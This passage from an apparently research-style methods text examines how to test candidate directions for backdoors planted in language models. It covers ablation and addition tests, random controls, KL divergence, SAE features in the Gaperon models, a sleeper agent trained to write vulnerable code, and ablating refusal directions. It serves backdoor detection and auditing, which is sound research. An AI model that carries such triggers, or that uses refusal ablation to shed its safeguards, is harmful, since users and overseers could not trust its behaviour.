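Every real ablation lowered the refusal rate more than its controls did, but the controls also lowered it substantially. On Gemma, ablating the main refusal direction lowered the rate by 46.9 points, and one of the random controls lowered it by 22.6. On Qwen, the real ablation lowered it by 26.6 points and the controls by an average of 11.2. Comparing the ablated Qwen only with the untouched model would therefore overstate the effect specific to the refusal direction, because random directions produced a drop about two fifths as large on average.

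Three controls are too few for a firm conclusion. If the candidate were no better than a random direction, it would beat all three by luck one time in four. Reducing that chance to one in 20 would take 19 controls. The controls on Gemma also differ from one another by up to 25 points, more than sampling error on 128 prompts would readily explain, so comparing against a single control could make the candidate look better or worse than it is.

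The damage a control does varies between models. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, repeated the refusal experiment on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that the estimated direction lowered refusal but a random direction of matched size did not. So the keyholder has to run the controls on the model being tested.

Random directions are also a weak control here, as they are for cosines, because the model may barely use most of them. A stricter control would be an equal-sized disturbance along the direction that separates cooking prompts from law prompts, which the model does use.

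Kim and colleagues ran their random controls on refusal directions, so these provide little evidence about how easily a disturbance could stop the insult. On Gemma, the direction from the last prompt token serves as a rough control. Editing layers 12 to 34 along it did not stop the insult, which shows that not every direction works. But that edit may have removed less from the activations than the successful one did.

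### False positives

#### A broken model

Ablation can lower the attack success rate (ASR) by breaking the model, because a model that produces gibberish no longer produces insults. Arditi points out a similar problem with measuring refusal. An ablated model that only repeated the word "turtle" would count as not refusing, because its output contains no refusal phrase.

Kim and colleagues compared their method with other defences, including CROW, which fine-tunes the model. CROW lowered Gemma's mean ASR over six backdoors from 99.5% to 5%, a share of 0.96, close to the 1.00 for their own method. But Gemma lost 14.8% of its benchmark performance on average, and its rate of answering harmful requests rose by almost 20 points. On the model with the year-prefix insult, CROW lowered the ASR to 0%, but the score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 68% to 40%.

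Benchmarks are slow to run on every candidate. A quicker check is the KL divergence on clean prompts, which measures how much the ablation changes the model's next-token probabilities. The original model answers each untriggered prompt. At every token of the answer, the keyholder compares the original probabilities p with the ablated model's probabilities p′ in the same context,

KL = Σ_v p(v) ln(p(v) / p′(v)),

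where v runs over the vocabulary, and then averages over tokens and prompts. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the ablated model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, removing the backdoor direction produced averages of 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen. The fine-tuning defences produced 0.38 to 0.73.

The divergence should be large on triggered prompts, because the model ought to stop insulting the user. For the "BadMagic" insult on Gemma, removing the direction gave a divergence of 0.05 on clean prompts and 4.5 on triggered ones. CROW gave 0.97 and 2.6, so it changed ordinary answers much more and triggered answers less.

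Ablation can damage a model's behaviour on some kinds of prompt even when the average divergence on clean prompts is low. When Kim and colleagues removed the same backdoor direction without protecting refusal, the average divergence was only 0.04, but the share of harmful requests that Gemma answered rose by 14 percentage points. The clean prompts were ordinary questions, so the average did not measure changes in how the model handles dangerous ones. The keyholder should include clean prompts that are close to the planted behaviour.

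#### Blocking the behaviour in general

Ablating a candidate direction may lower the attack success rate because the model can no longer produce the behaviour at all, with or without the trigger. For example, ablating a general direction for insults might stop the model from saying "You are stupid!" without affecting whatever detects the trigger.

The keyholder can check whether an ablation suppresses the behaviour in general by asking for it openly, for example by telling the model to play a rude character who insults the user. Suppose the backdoored model complies with 80% of such requests. If it still complies with 75% after the keyholder ablates the reference, but with only 5% after the keyholder ablates the candidate, then ablating the candidate suppresses insults in general. For the backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, the keyholder can check whether the model still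 refuses harmful ones after each ablation.

Research on refusal suggests that recognising an input and responding to it can be separate steps in a model. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. By analogy, a model might still recognise the trigger "BadMagic" after an ablation that stops it from insulting anyone.

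Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. It may satisfy an auditor who wants the insults to stop. It should get less credit as a test of recovery, because anyone who knows the behaviour can compute a direction for insults without investigating the backdoor. The reference direction also has to pass the open-request check, particularly if the keyholder computed it from the text of the insulting answers.

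#### Keyword scoring

The ASR depends on a rule for recognising the behaviour, and the common rules are crude. For the API-key backdoor, Kim and colleagues count only answers containing one exact string, so a model that inserted the same fake key with one digit changed would count as repaired. For the refusing backdoor, they look for phrases such as "sorry", "as an AI" and "will not", which would miss an ablated model's reply of "I can't help with that". The insult list would also miss a model that switched from "stupid" to "idiot", a plausible change because the backdoor direction raises the probability of several insults.

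Errors of this kind do no harm if they stay constant. Suppose the rule wrongly counts a fraction α of ordinary answers and misses a fraction β of backdoored ones. When the true rate is p, the measured rate is

α + (1 − α − β)p.

The factor 1 − α − β cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the share. It no longer cancels when ablation changes the wording of the bad answers, because β then rises and the measured ASR falls without any real improvement. The simplest protection is to read a sample of the answers after ablation.

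Even a rule that detects the planted reply perfectly can miss a trigger that still changes the answer in some other way. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) show how this can happen in *Backdoor Collapse*, though through fine-tuning rather than ablation. They started with a Qwen model that began its answer with "Aha" when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Then they trained in two triggers of their own, which made the model reply "What can I say". They report that the attacker's trigger then tends to produce the new reply instead of the old one. At that stage, an ASR that counted only "Aha" would make the backdoor appear to be disappearing, although the trigger still controlled the answer. They needed a further round of training to restore normal answers.

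The remedy is to compare the ablated model's answer to each triggered prompt with the original model's answer to the same prompt without the trigger. If the ablation has removed the backdoor, these answers should be about as similar as two ordinary answers to the same prompt.

### False negatives

#### Redundant directions

A direction can carry the backdoor and still have a share near 0. Suppose the model insults the user whenever the activation is large along either u₁ or u₂, and the trigger raises both. Ablating only one direction leaves the other to produce the insult, so each has a share of 0. Ablating both prevents the insult, so together they have a share of 1.

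Refusal is partly spread across several directions. In the table of random controls, neither the main refusal direction nor the three further ones accounted for all refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is too vague. The directions differed, and ablation left several components of refusal in place. *Minionese* describes a stronger result by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions in which any member can control refusal.

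Normalising corrects for redundancy only if the reference has the same redundancy. If the reference is a blend of u₁ and u₂, ablating it may remove far more attack success than ablating either direction alone, and a searcher who found u₁ exactly would get a low score. To check for this, the keyholder can ablate the rest of the reference subspace, first without the candidate and then with it. If the backdoor survives the first ablation but not the second, the candidate was carrying it.

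#### Compensation by later layers

After ablation at one layer, later layers can rebuild the signal, and a model may also have parallel routes to the same behaviour. In early experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, for example, Arditi and his collaborators identified a set of attention heads that could induce refusal. When they disabled those heads on harmful prompts, or replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from a harmless prompt, the model still refused strongly. But when they extracted the average refusal signal from the same heads and subtracted it, the model stopped refusing.

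A behaviour may survive when one source of its signal is disabled. Its survival doesn't show that later layers reacted to the loss, because other routes may have been active all along. To test whether later layers rebuild a backdoor direction, the keyholder can ablate the candidate at one layer, then at that layer and all later ones. An increase from 0.1 to 0.9 in the share of attack success removed suggests that later layers were writing the direction back.

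#### The wrong layer

If the keyholder ablates at a layer before the model has produced the backdoor signal, there is nothing to remove. If the keyholder ablates late, other layers may already have used the signal. On Gemma, Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor direction starts to separate triggered from untriggered prompts more strongly in the middle layers.

Lin and colleagues observed something similar, though their evidence is less direct. They plotted the activations of several triggers in two dimensions. The activations formed complicated patterns at layer 17 but clustered together in the last layer. However, part of their training is designed to pull the final-layer activations of the defender's triggers together, so tight clusters there are less surprising. The two-dimensional projection could also hide a clean direction at layer 17.

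The keyholder can sweep the candidate over layers, as long as they sweep the random controls over the same layers. If a candidate's score is its highest share over 30 layers, each control's score should be its highest share over the same 30.

### Three steering vectors and a sleeper agent

A 2025 capstone project for an AI safety course appears to contradict the successful removals. Its author fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA to write vulnerable code when the trigger was present and secure code otherwise, then tried to suppress the vulnerable code with three steering vectors, one from contrasts about code, one from contrasts about sentiment and one from the trigger word. The author added each vector at three strengths and tested 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without.

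None of the vectors significantly reduced the vulnerable code on triggered prompts, and they seemed to increase it slightly on untriggered ones. They had almost no effect at the lowest strength and made the model incoherent at the highest. With the vectors applied, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it intended to avoid vulnerabilities, but in most cases it still showed the backdoor behavior. The author concluded that sleeper agents are resilient to activation steering.

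That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, because the project added fixed vectors and did not ablate any direction. Suppose triggered activations lie between 4 and 8 units along a direction, and untriggered ones lie near 0. Subtracting 5 units leaves the triggered activations between −1 and 3, so some prompts keep much of the signal, and moves the untriggered ones to near −5. Ablation puts them all at 0. Arditi reports anecdotally that ablating the refusal direction reliably stopped the model from refusing while keeping it coherent, and that subtracting the direction at particular layers did not.

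The project also had no tested reference direction. Before using the code and sentiment vectors, the author checked that reversing them made an ordinary Llama write more vulnerable code, and found a moderate effect. The trigger-word vector had no such check. If none of the three vectors pointed along the backdoor, their failure is not evidence of how a direction that does would perform. The scoring is also uncertain, because another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and even the best judge the author tried misclassified a fairly high proportion of the test samples.

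The project's code vector could influence how securely an ordinary model writes code, but it barely affected the backdoored model once the trigger was present. Someone searching without the trigger, who knows only that the hidden behaviour is insecure code, therefore can't assume that a general direction for secure code will control the backdoor. Ablating all three vectors, as well as a direction computed from triggered and untriggered prompts, would show whether the project failed because of the vectors or because of how its author applied them.

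## Adding the direction to clean prompts

Ablation tests whether the backdoor needs a direction. The opposite test is whether the direction is enough by itself. The keyholder adds the candidate to the activations on untriggered prompts and counts how often the behaviour appears. A convenient score is

share induced = (rate with addition − ATR) / (ASR − ATR).

If the ASR is 100%, the ATR is 2% and the model insults 51% of users when the candidate is added, the share induced is (51 − 2)/(100 − 2) = 0.5.

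### Scaling the addition to the trigger's shift

The share induced means little unless we know how much of the candidate the keyholder added. A very short vector changes nothing and a very long one wrecks the output, so almost any direction has some strength at which the model behaves oddly. The natural unit is the shift that the trigger itself causes, δ = μᵗ − μᵒ, measured at the layer and token positions where the keyholder adds the candidate. There are two ways to use it. For a unit vector u and a strength k, the keyholder can add a fixed length,

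h′ = h + k‖δ‖u,

or only as much of u as the trigger adds,

h′ = h + k(u·δ)u.

In the two-number example, δ = (3, 4), which has length 5. The candidate u = (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with δ. At k = 1, the first version adds (5, 0) and the second adds (3, 0). The two versions are identical for a candidate that points exactly along δ.

The second version is stricter because a candidate perpendicular to the trigger's shift adds nothing and fails, even if that direction can strongly affect the output. The first version is useful for learning whether a direction can produce the behaviour at a realistic size. In both versions, the keyholder should raise k from 0 to slightly above 1 and plot the whole curve. If the insult appears only at k = 10, the model is in a state that the trigger never puts it in.

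The addition test needs controls too. The keyholder should add vectors of the same length along random directions and along unrelated contrasts, such as cooking versus law, and check that the answers remain coherent.

### A curve from image classifiers

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports a curve scaled in this way. The study took an image classifier with ten classes, whose trigger was a small white square in the corner, and computed the usual normalised difference in means. It then moved the features of 100 clean images along this direction, measuring the distance as a fraction of the shift that the trigger causes in the same image. (The printed formula omits the length of that shift, but the study defines it and places the triggered features at a fraction of 1.)

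Without the direction added, the average probability of the attacker's class was about 7%, close to the 10% expected by chance. The average rose to about 90% when the addition was 0.6 times the trigger's shift and to nearly 100% at the full shift, then stayed there up to 1.5 times the shift. The probability varied most between images when the addition was between 0.3 and 0.7 times the shift.

The study concludes that small steps along the direction are enough to flip a prediction. This is less clear than it seems, because the direction is an average over images, while each step is measured as a fraction of the full length of the image's own shift. If an image's shift has a cosine of 0.6 with the average direction, a step of 0.6 of the shift's length goes as far along that direction as the trigger does.

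It matters more that the features came from just before the final layer, which multiplies them by a weight matrix to get a score for each class. Adding the direction raised the score of the attacker's class and barely changed the others. When one score rises steadily and the others stay fixed, the log odds of that class rise in a straight line and its probability follows an S-shaped curve. Going from 7% to 90% is an increase of about 4.8 in log odds, and the same slope would give about 99.5% at the full shift, which matches the reported result. Any direction that raised this score at the same rate would have produced the same curve, including one taken from the final layer's weights without looking at a triggered image. The study reports no random-direction control. A random direction would probably have done much worse, so a comparison with the weight vector for the attacker's class would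 be more informative.

### Reaching the output by another route

A result from the same study explains why a good curve is weak evidence. The study tested images optimised only to make the classifier choose the attacker's class, without reference to the backdoor direction. Small changes to the pixels succeeded on 97% to 99% of images in the ten-class dataset for three of the four kinds of backdoor, and on 22% for the fourth. The success rate alone couldn't show whether these changes used the backdoor. A picture of a cat may be labelled as a dog because it activates the backdoor, or because it has picked up some of the features that the classifier uses to recognise dogs. Telling these apart required measuring how far each image moved the features along the reference direction.

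Adding a candidate direction to clean prompts only tests whether the model produces the insult. Many different changes to the model's internal activations could produce it, so passing the test does not show that the candidate is the direction the trigger uses.

#### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors

A 2024 forum post started from a vector that Mack and Turner's search method had found in a chat model with 1.8 billion parameters. Adding this vector at layer 8 made the model answer ordinary requests in Python. The author then searched for other vectors that produced the same activations at layer 16, requiring each new one to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, and roughly the first 800 vectors still made the model write code, mostly Python with some JavaScript, on prompts that the search hadn't used. Later vectors produced refusals or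 jailbreaks.

If a keyholder had planted a backdoor that makes a model write code, all 800 of these perpendicular vectors might pass an unscaled addition test, but very few could match the reference. Their squared cosines with any unit vector add up to at most 1, so at most one could have a cosine above 0.71 with the reference, and at most four could reach 0.5.

The new vectors needed a length of around 20, though, while the original had a length of 7. Shortening some of them to 7 made the model refuse again. Scaling the vectors to the same length would therefore have exposed a good part of the problem.

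There may be a single coding direction, with each vector containing a little of it. If 800 perpendicular vectors share a direction equally, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800 ≈ 0.035 with it. At length 20, each would then contribute at most 0.7 units along it. The original vector would contribute the same amount with a cosine of 0.1. If so, the average of the vectors should also work, but it would need rescaling, because averaging n perpendicular vectors of equal length divides the length by √n. The plain average of the first 20 produced a refusal, while rescaled averages produced code. This fits the single-direction explanation but doesn't rule out others. For example, the layers in between are nonlinear and may map quite different inputs to nearly the same output. The author was unsure which explanation was right, and nobody seems to have settled it since.

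#### How far non-identifiability goes

Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude more broadly from their argument about inert components that a vector's effect on behaviour can never show that it is the model's own representation of a trait. They also tested this by adding random perpendicular components to vectors that control traits such as formality. Automatic classifiers scored outputs from the original and altered vectors almost the same, with average differences of 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen.

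Their measurements of the next-token scores are less favourable. Adding the perpendicular vector at the same length as the original moved the scores 54% to 105% as much as adding the original did. So the perpendicular vector changed the output a great deal, in ways that a formality classifier doesn't measure.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that, on Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the original vector with a random one of equal length. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 moves the activation by 1, while swapping one unit vector for another perpendicular to it moves the activation by √2. Geometry alone would therefore give a ratio of about 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, even if the model were equally sensitive in every direction. The Llama ratios, 0.47 to 0.68, are somewhat lower and may reflect a real difference in sensitivity between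 directions.

A test that counts only "You are stupid!" responses can treat two vectors as equivalent even when their other effects are quite different. A keyholder could distinguish many such pairs by comparing the model's full next-token probabilities under the candidate and under the reference, though no test of the output can detect differences that don't affect it.

#### Waking a dormant pathway

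A candidate can even combine two directions. The trigger changes activations along the first, but this doesn't affect later layers. Activations along the second do affect later layers, but the trigger never changes them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls the second kind dormant.

Suppose the first of two numbers rises when the trigger is present but has no further effect, while raising the second makes the model insult the user. The trigger's shift is (4, 0). A searcher submits u = (0.71, 0.71), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the shift. The component of the shift along u is (2, 2), so even the stricter version of the addition test raises the second number by 2, and the model may start insulting people. But the trigger itself doesn't change the second number, so the real backdoor must produce the insult somewhere else in the model.

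Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in a language model that had to choose which of two names completed a sentence. A direction trained to change the answer appeared to encode the positions of the names, although it lay inside an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion, and they validated one such direction with further experiments. Other researchers dispute their interpretation of the MLP case.

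In the toy example, adding the whole shift, (4, 0), does nothing, while adding only part of it produces the insult. As a check, the keyholder should therefore start by copying the complete triggered activation into the clean run at the chosen layer and positions and measuring the effect.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing the effect of every learned direction with the effect of this copying. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In one small Qwen model judging film reviews, a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation. The training for that direction kept rewarding larger effects. Across fourteen models, training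 the direction to match the network's own effect instead removed most of the excess.

A short calculation shows how this can mislead a keyholder. Let w be the gradient of the behaviour's log odds, so that adding a small vector x changes the log odds by w·x, and let θ be the angle between w and the trigger's shift δ. The full shift changes the log odds by w·δ = ‖w‖‖δ‖cos θ. The two versions of the addition test reward different candidates:

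| Version of the test | Candidate with the largest effect | Its effect relative to the full shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length ‖δ‖ | Along w | 1/cos θ |
| Only the trigger's component | Halfway between w and δ | (1 + 1/cos θ)/2 |

If cos θ = 0.2, the trigger's own direction is not the strongest candidate in either test. The strongest candidate in the fixed-length test has five times the effect of the full shift, but its cosine with δ is only 0.2. In the stricter test, the strongest candidate has three times the effect of the full shift and a cosine of 0.77 with δ.

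A candidate that induces the behaviour at a much lower strength than the reference is suspect and should not get a higher score for it. This matters for searches that train a vector to make a known reply more likely. Qin and colleagues ran such a search and found vectors that worked but that they could not interpret.

### Testing the same features both ways

*LLM Forensics* tested SAE features in the Gaperon models by addition and ablation. For addition, it took 100 English prompts without a trigger, added one feature's direction at a time, and counted how many continuations switched to French or German. For ablation, it appended the trigger to the same prompts and removed up to ten selected features.

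Ablating SAE features carries a risk that ordinary directional ablation doesn't. The experimenter first replaces the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of it, then sets the chosen features to zero. If the reconstruction has already lost the backdoor, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that zeroing the features removed it. The study therefore counts an ablation only if the model still switches language on at least half of the triggered prompts with the full reconstruction in place. One SAE had a feature that identified the French trigger perfectly, but the SAE's reconstruction alone cut the switching rate to 0%, so without this rule, ablating the feature would have appeared to remove the backdoor completely.

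For each of four sets of SAEs, the table gives the best addition result and the largest valid fall under ablation. The two numbers in a row may come from different SAEs. The researchers trained the larger model's SAEs on text with extra triggers, and the smaller model's on a sample of the ordinary pretraining mix. Sets outside the table sometimes did better on one of the tests. At layer 15 of the larger model, for example, adding a feature from an SAE trained on the ordinary mix switched 95% of clean prompts to French.

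| Model and trigger | Layer | Clean prompts switched by addition | Fall in switching under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, French | 15 | 89% | 79 points |
| 8 billion parameters, German | 15 | 0% | 92 points |
| 1 billion parameters, French | 8 | 98% | 5 points |
| 1 billion parameters, German | 12 | 4% | 86 points |

Only the first row passes both tests, and both of its results come from the same SAE. Ablating that SAE's features lowered the French rate from 82% to 3%. The 98% in the third row would look like strong evidence if only the addition test were reported, but no valid ablation in that set lowered the French rate by more than 5 points. An SAE trained on text with extra triggers gave the opposite result at the same layer. Ablating its features lowered the rate by at least 80 points, but adding any one of them switched at most 4% of clean prompts.

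In the larger model's sets, the attention and MLP features that detected the trigger without controlling it switched at most 2% of clean prompts to French and lowered the triggered rate by at most 4 points. These features serve as a control for the positive results, showing that adding an arbitrary trigger-related feature does not make this model write French.

The researchers suggest that German is hard to induce because it made up less than 1% of the training data, but one of their own results counts against this explanation. When they trained SAEs on text without triggers, a feature at layer 15 switched 93% of clean prompts to German, so adding one direction can evidently make the model write German.

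Two other explanations seem at least as likely. One is that the added signal was too weak. The study set the strength at 0.5 to 4 times the feature's maximum on clean prompts. A feature that hardly ever fires without the trigger may have a very small maximum there, so even four times that amount could be far less than the trigger adds. The other explanation is that the feature doesn't specify German. In the SAE with the strongest French result, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and German triggers. If it represents only the presence of one of the triggers, adding it would not determine which language the model uses.

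### Trigger signal and output signal

Two different directions, one representing "the trigger is present" and the other "write French now", can both pass the addition test, and both may remove the backdoor when ablated. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traced the French backdoor in the larger Gaperon model through three stages. Early attention heads combine the pieces of the Latin phrase at its last token. The signal then travels through the middle layers, perpendicular to the model's ordinary representation of French, and the last MLP turns it into higher scores for French words. According to the study, a defence that looks for language-like representations in the middle layers would miss the signal.

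The SAEs trained without triggers appear to have learned directions that produce French and German while losing what the trigger uses. Their features switched 91% of clean prompts to French and 93% to German, but their reconstructions preserved the backdoor on only 16% of French-triggered prompts and none of the German-triggered ones. This setting resembles a blind audit, although the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to test.

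The clearest way to separate the two signals is to add the candidate direction to the clean model that the backdoored one was trained from. An output signal should still produce the behaviour, because the clean model can already insult people or write French, while a trigger signal should do nothing, because the clean model never learned to connect it to the behaviour. This test is impossible for Gaperon because its developers planted the triggers during pretraining, which leaves no clean earlier model to use.

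A backdoor that requires a condition besides its trigger allows another test. Kim and colleagues' API-key backdoor, for example, acts only on requests for code. If the keyholder adds the candidate direction to a request for a recipe and the direction is a trigger signal, the model should still give an ordinary recipe. If a fake key appears in the recipe, the candidate is closer to an output signal.

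| Test | Trigger signal | Output signal |
|---|---|---|
| Add it in the backdoored model | Behaviour appears | Behaviour appears |
| Add it in the clean model | No behaviour | Behaviour appears |
| Add it where the backdoor's condition isn't met | No behaviour | Behaviour appears |
| Measure it when a user openly asks for the behaviour | Low | High |
| Ablate it when a user openly asks for the behaviour | Model still complies | Model stops complying |

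Real candidates will often be mixtures and give intermediate results. A direction can also represent the model's decision to act, which comes after it checks the condition but before it chooses any words. Adding such a direction could make the model put the fake key in a recipe, while the activation along it could stay low when a user openly asks for a fake key.

Whether the difference between the trigger signal and the output signal matters depends on the defender's goal. Either signal is enough to screen a model for hidden behaviour, since adding either one produces the behaviour. Removing either one is also enough if the defender only wants the insults to stop. Removing an output signal is a poor repair when the behaviour has legitimate uses, because a bilingual model should still write French and a chat model should still refuse dangerous requests. A monitor for attacks needs the trigger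 signal, because a monitor that used the output signal would raise an alarm every time a user asked for a French translation.

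## Agreement across layers, random seeds and models

A good score from one layer, one run of the search and one model may be luck, so the keyholder should repeat the test with other layers, random seeds and models. This shows whether the result is stable, but a stable result can still be wrong because the search may fail in the same way at every layer and on every run.

### The profile across layers

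If a searcher submits a direction u_ℓ for every layer ℓ, the keyholder can compute a reference r_ℓ for every layer too and plot

c_ℓ = cos(u_ℓ, r_ℓ).

A layer profile with a cosine of 0.6 at ten consecutive layers is weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations, because neighbouring layers share most of their content. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so the trigger's shift at one layer is still present at the next, along with whatever the next layer adds.

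Suppose each layer adds a perpendicular piece half as long as the shift it receives. Neighbouring references then have a cosine of 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89. The cosine falls to 0.57 for references five layers apart and 0.33 for references ten layers apart. A searcher who found a direction with a cosine of 0.60 at layer 15 and resubmitted it at layer 20 would score about 0.60 × 0.57 = 0.34 there, having learned nothing new. The baseline for a direction carried from layer ℓ to layer m is

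c_ℓ · cos(r_ℓ, r_m),

as long as the rest of the candidate is unrelated to what the layers in between added. The keyholder can measure the second factor directly. A score at layer m is further evidence only if it beats this baseline. Even then, a searcher who used the same prompts at every layer has probably carried the same errors forward, so it is safer to treat the profile as one result with a shape. The same applies to averages over layers. When Kim and colleagues average an overlap over layers 12 to 34, they don't have 23 independent measurements.

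According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, late-layer cosines tend to be inflated because activations there concentrate along a few common directions. A rise in cosine over the last layers is therefore weak evidence of agreement unless it is larger than the rise for an unrelated contrast, such as cooking versus law.

How the cosine changes across layers can still be informative. When Iwahana and colleagues compared the directions of two backdoors with the same purpose, the cosines in the lower layers depended on the kinds of trigger, and in many cases they rose substantially from the middle layers onward. We would expect this if the early directions mostly reflect the trigger's words and the later ones reflect what the model is about to do.

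It also makes sense to start the profile where the trigger's representation forms. Lasnier and colleagues copied activations from runs with the real Gaperon trigger into runs with a matched fake one, and found that this happens between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. Before that, the activation at the trigger's last token can't yet contain the backdoor's signal, so a reference computed there would mostly reflect the wording.

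### Two studies of one trigger

Two studies of the Gaperon models by the same five researchers seem to contradict each other. In one, Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over the model's ordinary language circuits. In the other, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour*, they conclude that in the middle layers the signal for French is orthogonal to the natural French direction.

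The first conclusion comes from attention heads, many of them late in the model. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the head most shared between triggered French and ordinary French is at layer 27 of 32. Its average output after the French trigger has a cosine similarity of 0.37 with its average output on ordinary French text. Across the three model sizes and two languages, this similarity ranges from 0.13 to 0.80.

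For the second conclusion, the researchers trained a classifier at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The classifiers labelled natural French correctly at every layer. But they labelled English prompts with the trigger as English from about layer 17 to layer 26, and gave French a high probability only at the very end. Corrupting the activation at the trigger's last token removed the preference for French at any layer, so the signal was present all along.

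These findings are compatible because the signal can travel separately through the middle of the model and then feed late components that also handle ordinary French, which is how the second study describes its own result. The studies differ more on which late components matter. Lasnier and colleagues point to heads in layers 27 and 30, while the second study attributes 62% of the effect to the last MLP and 22% to attention at layer 17, which leaves little for those heads. The studies measured different quantities, so these results aren't directly comparable. But ablating the shared heads barely changed how well the 8-billion-parameter model predicted French, so the heads may not be essential for this trigger. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that the model has other pathways for producing French because it was trained on so much of it.

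The evidence does not support calling the signal "orthogonal" to natural French. To measure the angle, the researchers computed a natural French direction by averaging the differences between French and English versions of 30 sentences. These differences agreed only in layers 0 to 5, and agreed poorly in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hidden. The researchers conclude that those later layers have no stable French axis for the signal to be orthogonal to, and rely on their causal experiments instead.

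That may be too pessimistic about the average. If the cosine between two of the differences were typically only 0.1, the mean of 30 differences would still have a cosine of about 0.88 with the mean of infinitely many. The classifiers have a different weakness, which is that sixty activations in 4,096 dimensions can be separated along many directions, and each classifier picks one. So the trigger's signal is missing from the French direction that the classifier learned, but it may be present in others that separate the same activations.

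A searcher who knows only that the model sometimes switches to French might submit the difference between French and English text as a candidate. The first study suggests this candidate would get a fair score from about layer 27 onward, and the second suggests it would score near zero from layer 17 to layer 26. A keyholder would therefore reject it if they scored it only at layer 20, but might accept it if they scored it only at the last layer.

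Firing on most triggered prompts doesn't show that a last-layer feature is the true backdoor direction. At the last layer, *LLM Forensics* found an SAE feature that fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on triggered prompts. Adding the leading features at that layer never switched more than 3% of clean prompts to French, and ablating them left the rate of French on triggered prompts at 77%, compared with 71% before. These features reflect an output language that earlier layers have already determined.

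Other backdoors may already align with their output behaviour in the middle layers. Kim and colleagues averaged over layers 12 to 34 and found that the direction for a backdoor that refuses harmless requests overlaps heavily with the one for ordinary refusal. The last few layers alone couldn't produce an average that high, so a candidate built from the output behaviour would also score well in the middle layers of those models.

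### Repeating the search

Many searches start from a random point, and a different search seed may lead to a different candidate. For n candidates u₁, …, u_n of length 1 from n runs, the mean pairwise cosine is

P = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_(i<j) u_i·u_j.

If the search doesn't determine the sign of its candidates, the keyholder first flips them to point the same way. If each run returns a hundred candidates, as Mack and Turner's search does, the keyholder has to match each one with its closest counterpart in the other runs. Otherwise a few good candidates are hard to detect among the unrelated ones.

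Searchers like this measure because they can compute it without the trigger. But how high should it be? Suppose every candidate has cosine c with the reference r. Each can then be written as

u_i = c·r + √(1 − c²)·e_i,

where e_i is a unit vector perpendicular to r that represents the candidate's error. The cosine between two candidates is

u_i·u_j = c² + (1 − c²)(e_i·e_j).

In thousands of dimensions, two independent errors are almost perpendicular, so the last term is close to zero and the pairwise cosine should be about c². That gives about 0.81 for candidates that score 0.90 and about 0.09 for candidates that score 0.30.

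Now suppose the candidates score c = 0.30 but agree at P = 0.80. Solving for the errors gives

e_i·e_j = (0.80 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.78.

The search makes nearly the same errors on every run. It reliably finds something, but most of what it finds is not the reference direction. Someone who saw only the 0.80 might mistake the result for a success.

The two cases also respond differently to averaging. The mean of n candidates has a cosine with the reference of

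c / √((1 + (n − 1)P) / n).

Averaging the directions found in different runs gives a better estimate of the true direction if the runs' errors are independent. For example, if 20 runs each find a unit vector whose cosine similarity to the true direction is c = 0.30, independent errors would give an average cosine similarity between pairs of runs of about P = 0.09. The errors would then largely cancel, and the mean direction would have a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the true one. If P = 0.80, the runs share most of their error, so the mean direction's similarity to the true one is only 0.33, and more runs would barely increase it.

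An auditor without the trigger can use low agreement between runs to rule out that a search works consistently, but can't use high agreement to confirm that it does. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the average score can't exceed the square root in that formula, which approaches √P as the number of runs grows. If P is 0.04 across many runs, their average cosine with the true direction is at most about 0.2, although an individual run may have done much better.

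Sampling noise in the reference lowers c without affecting P, so the keyholder should divide c by the noise ceiling before squaring it. With a ceiling of 0.82, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.37, and the expected agreement rises from 0.09 to 0.13, which is still far below 0.80.

Runs may agree on a wrong direction because they all use the same prompts, or because the objective favours directions along which ordinary activations already vary a lot. A search that averages activations over a fixed set of prompts returns the same vector for every seed, so agreement between seeds is not evidence that the vector is correct. The searcher should change the prompts along with the seed. If the clean model from before the backdoor is available, the keyholder can also run the search on that model. A direction that appears there with the same consistency is not the backdoor. There seem to be no published figures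 on agreement between repeated searches for a backdoor, so it is unclear which of these errors are common in practice.

### Retraining the backdoor

Changing the search seed repeats the search on the same model, while changing the training seed produces a different model. Twenty successful searches on one backdoored model are therefore evidence only about that model, whose backdoor may have been unusually easy to find. A stronger test is to plant the same backdoor in several models trained with different seeds and report how many of them the search succeeds on.

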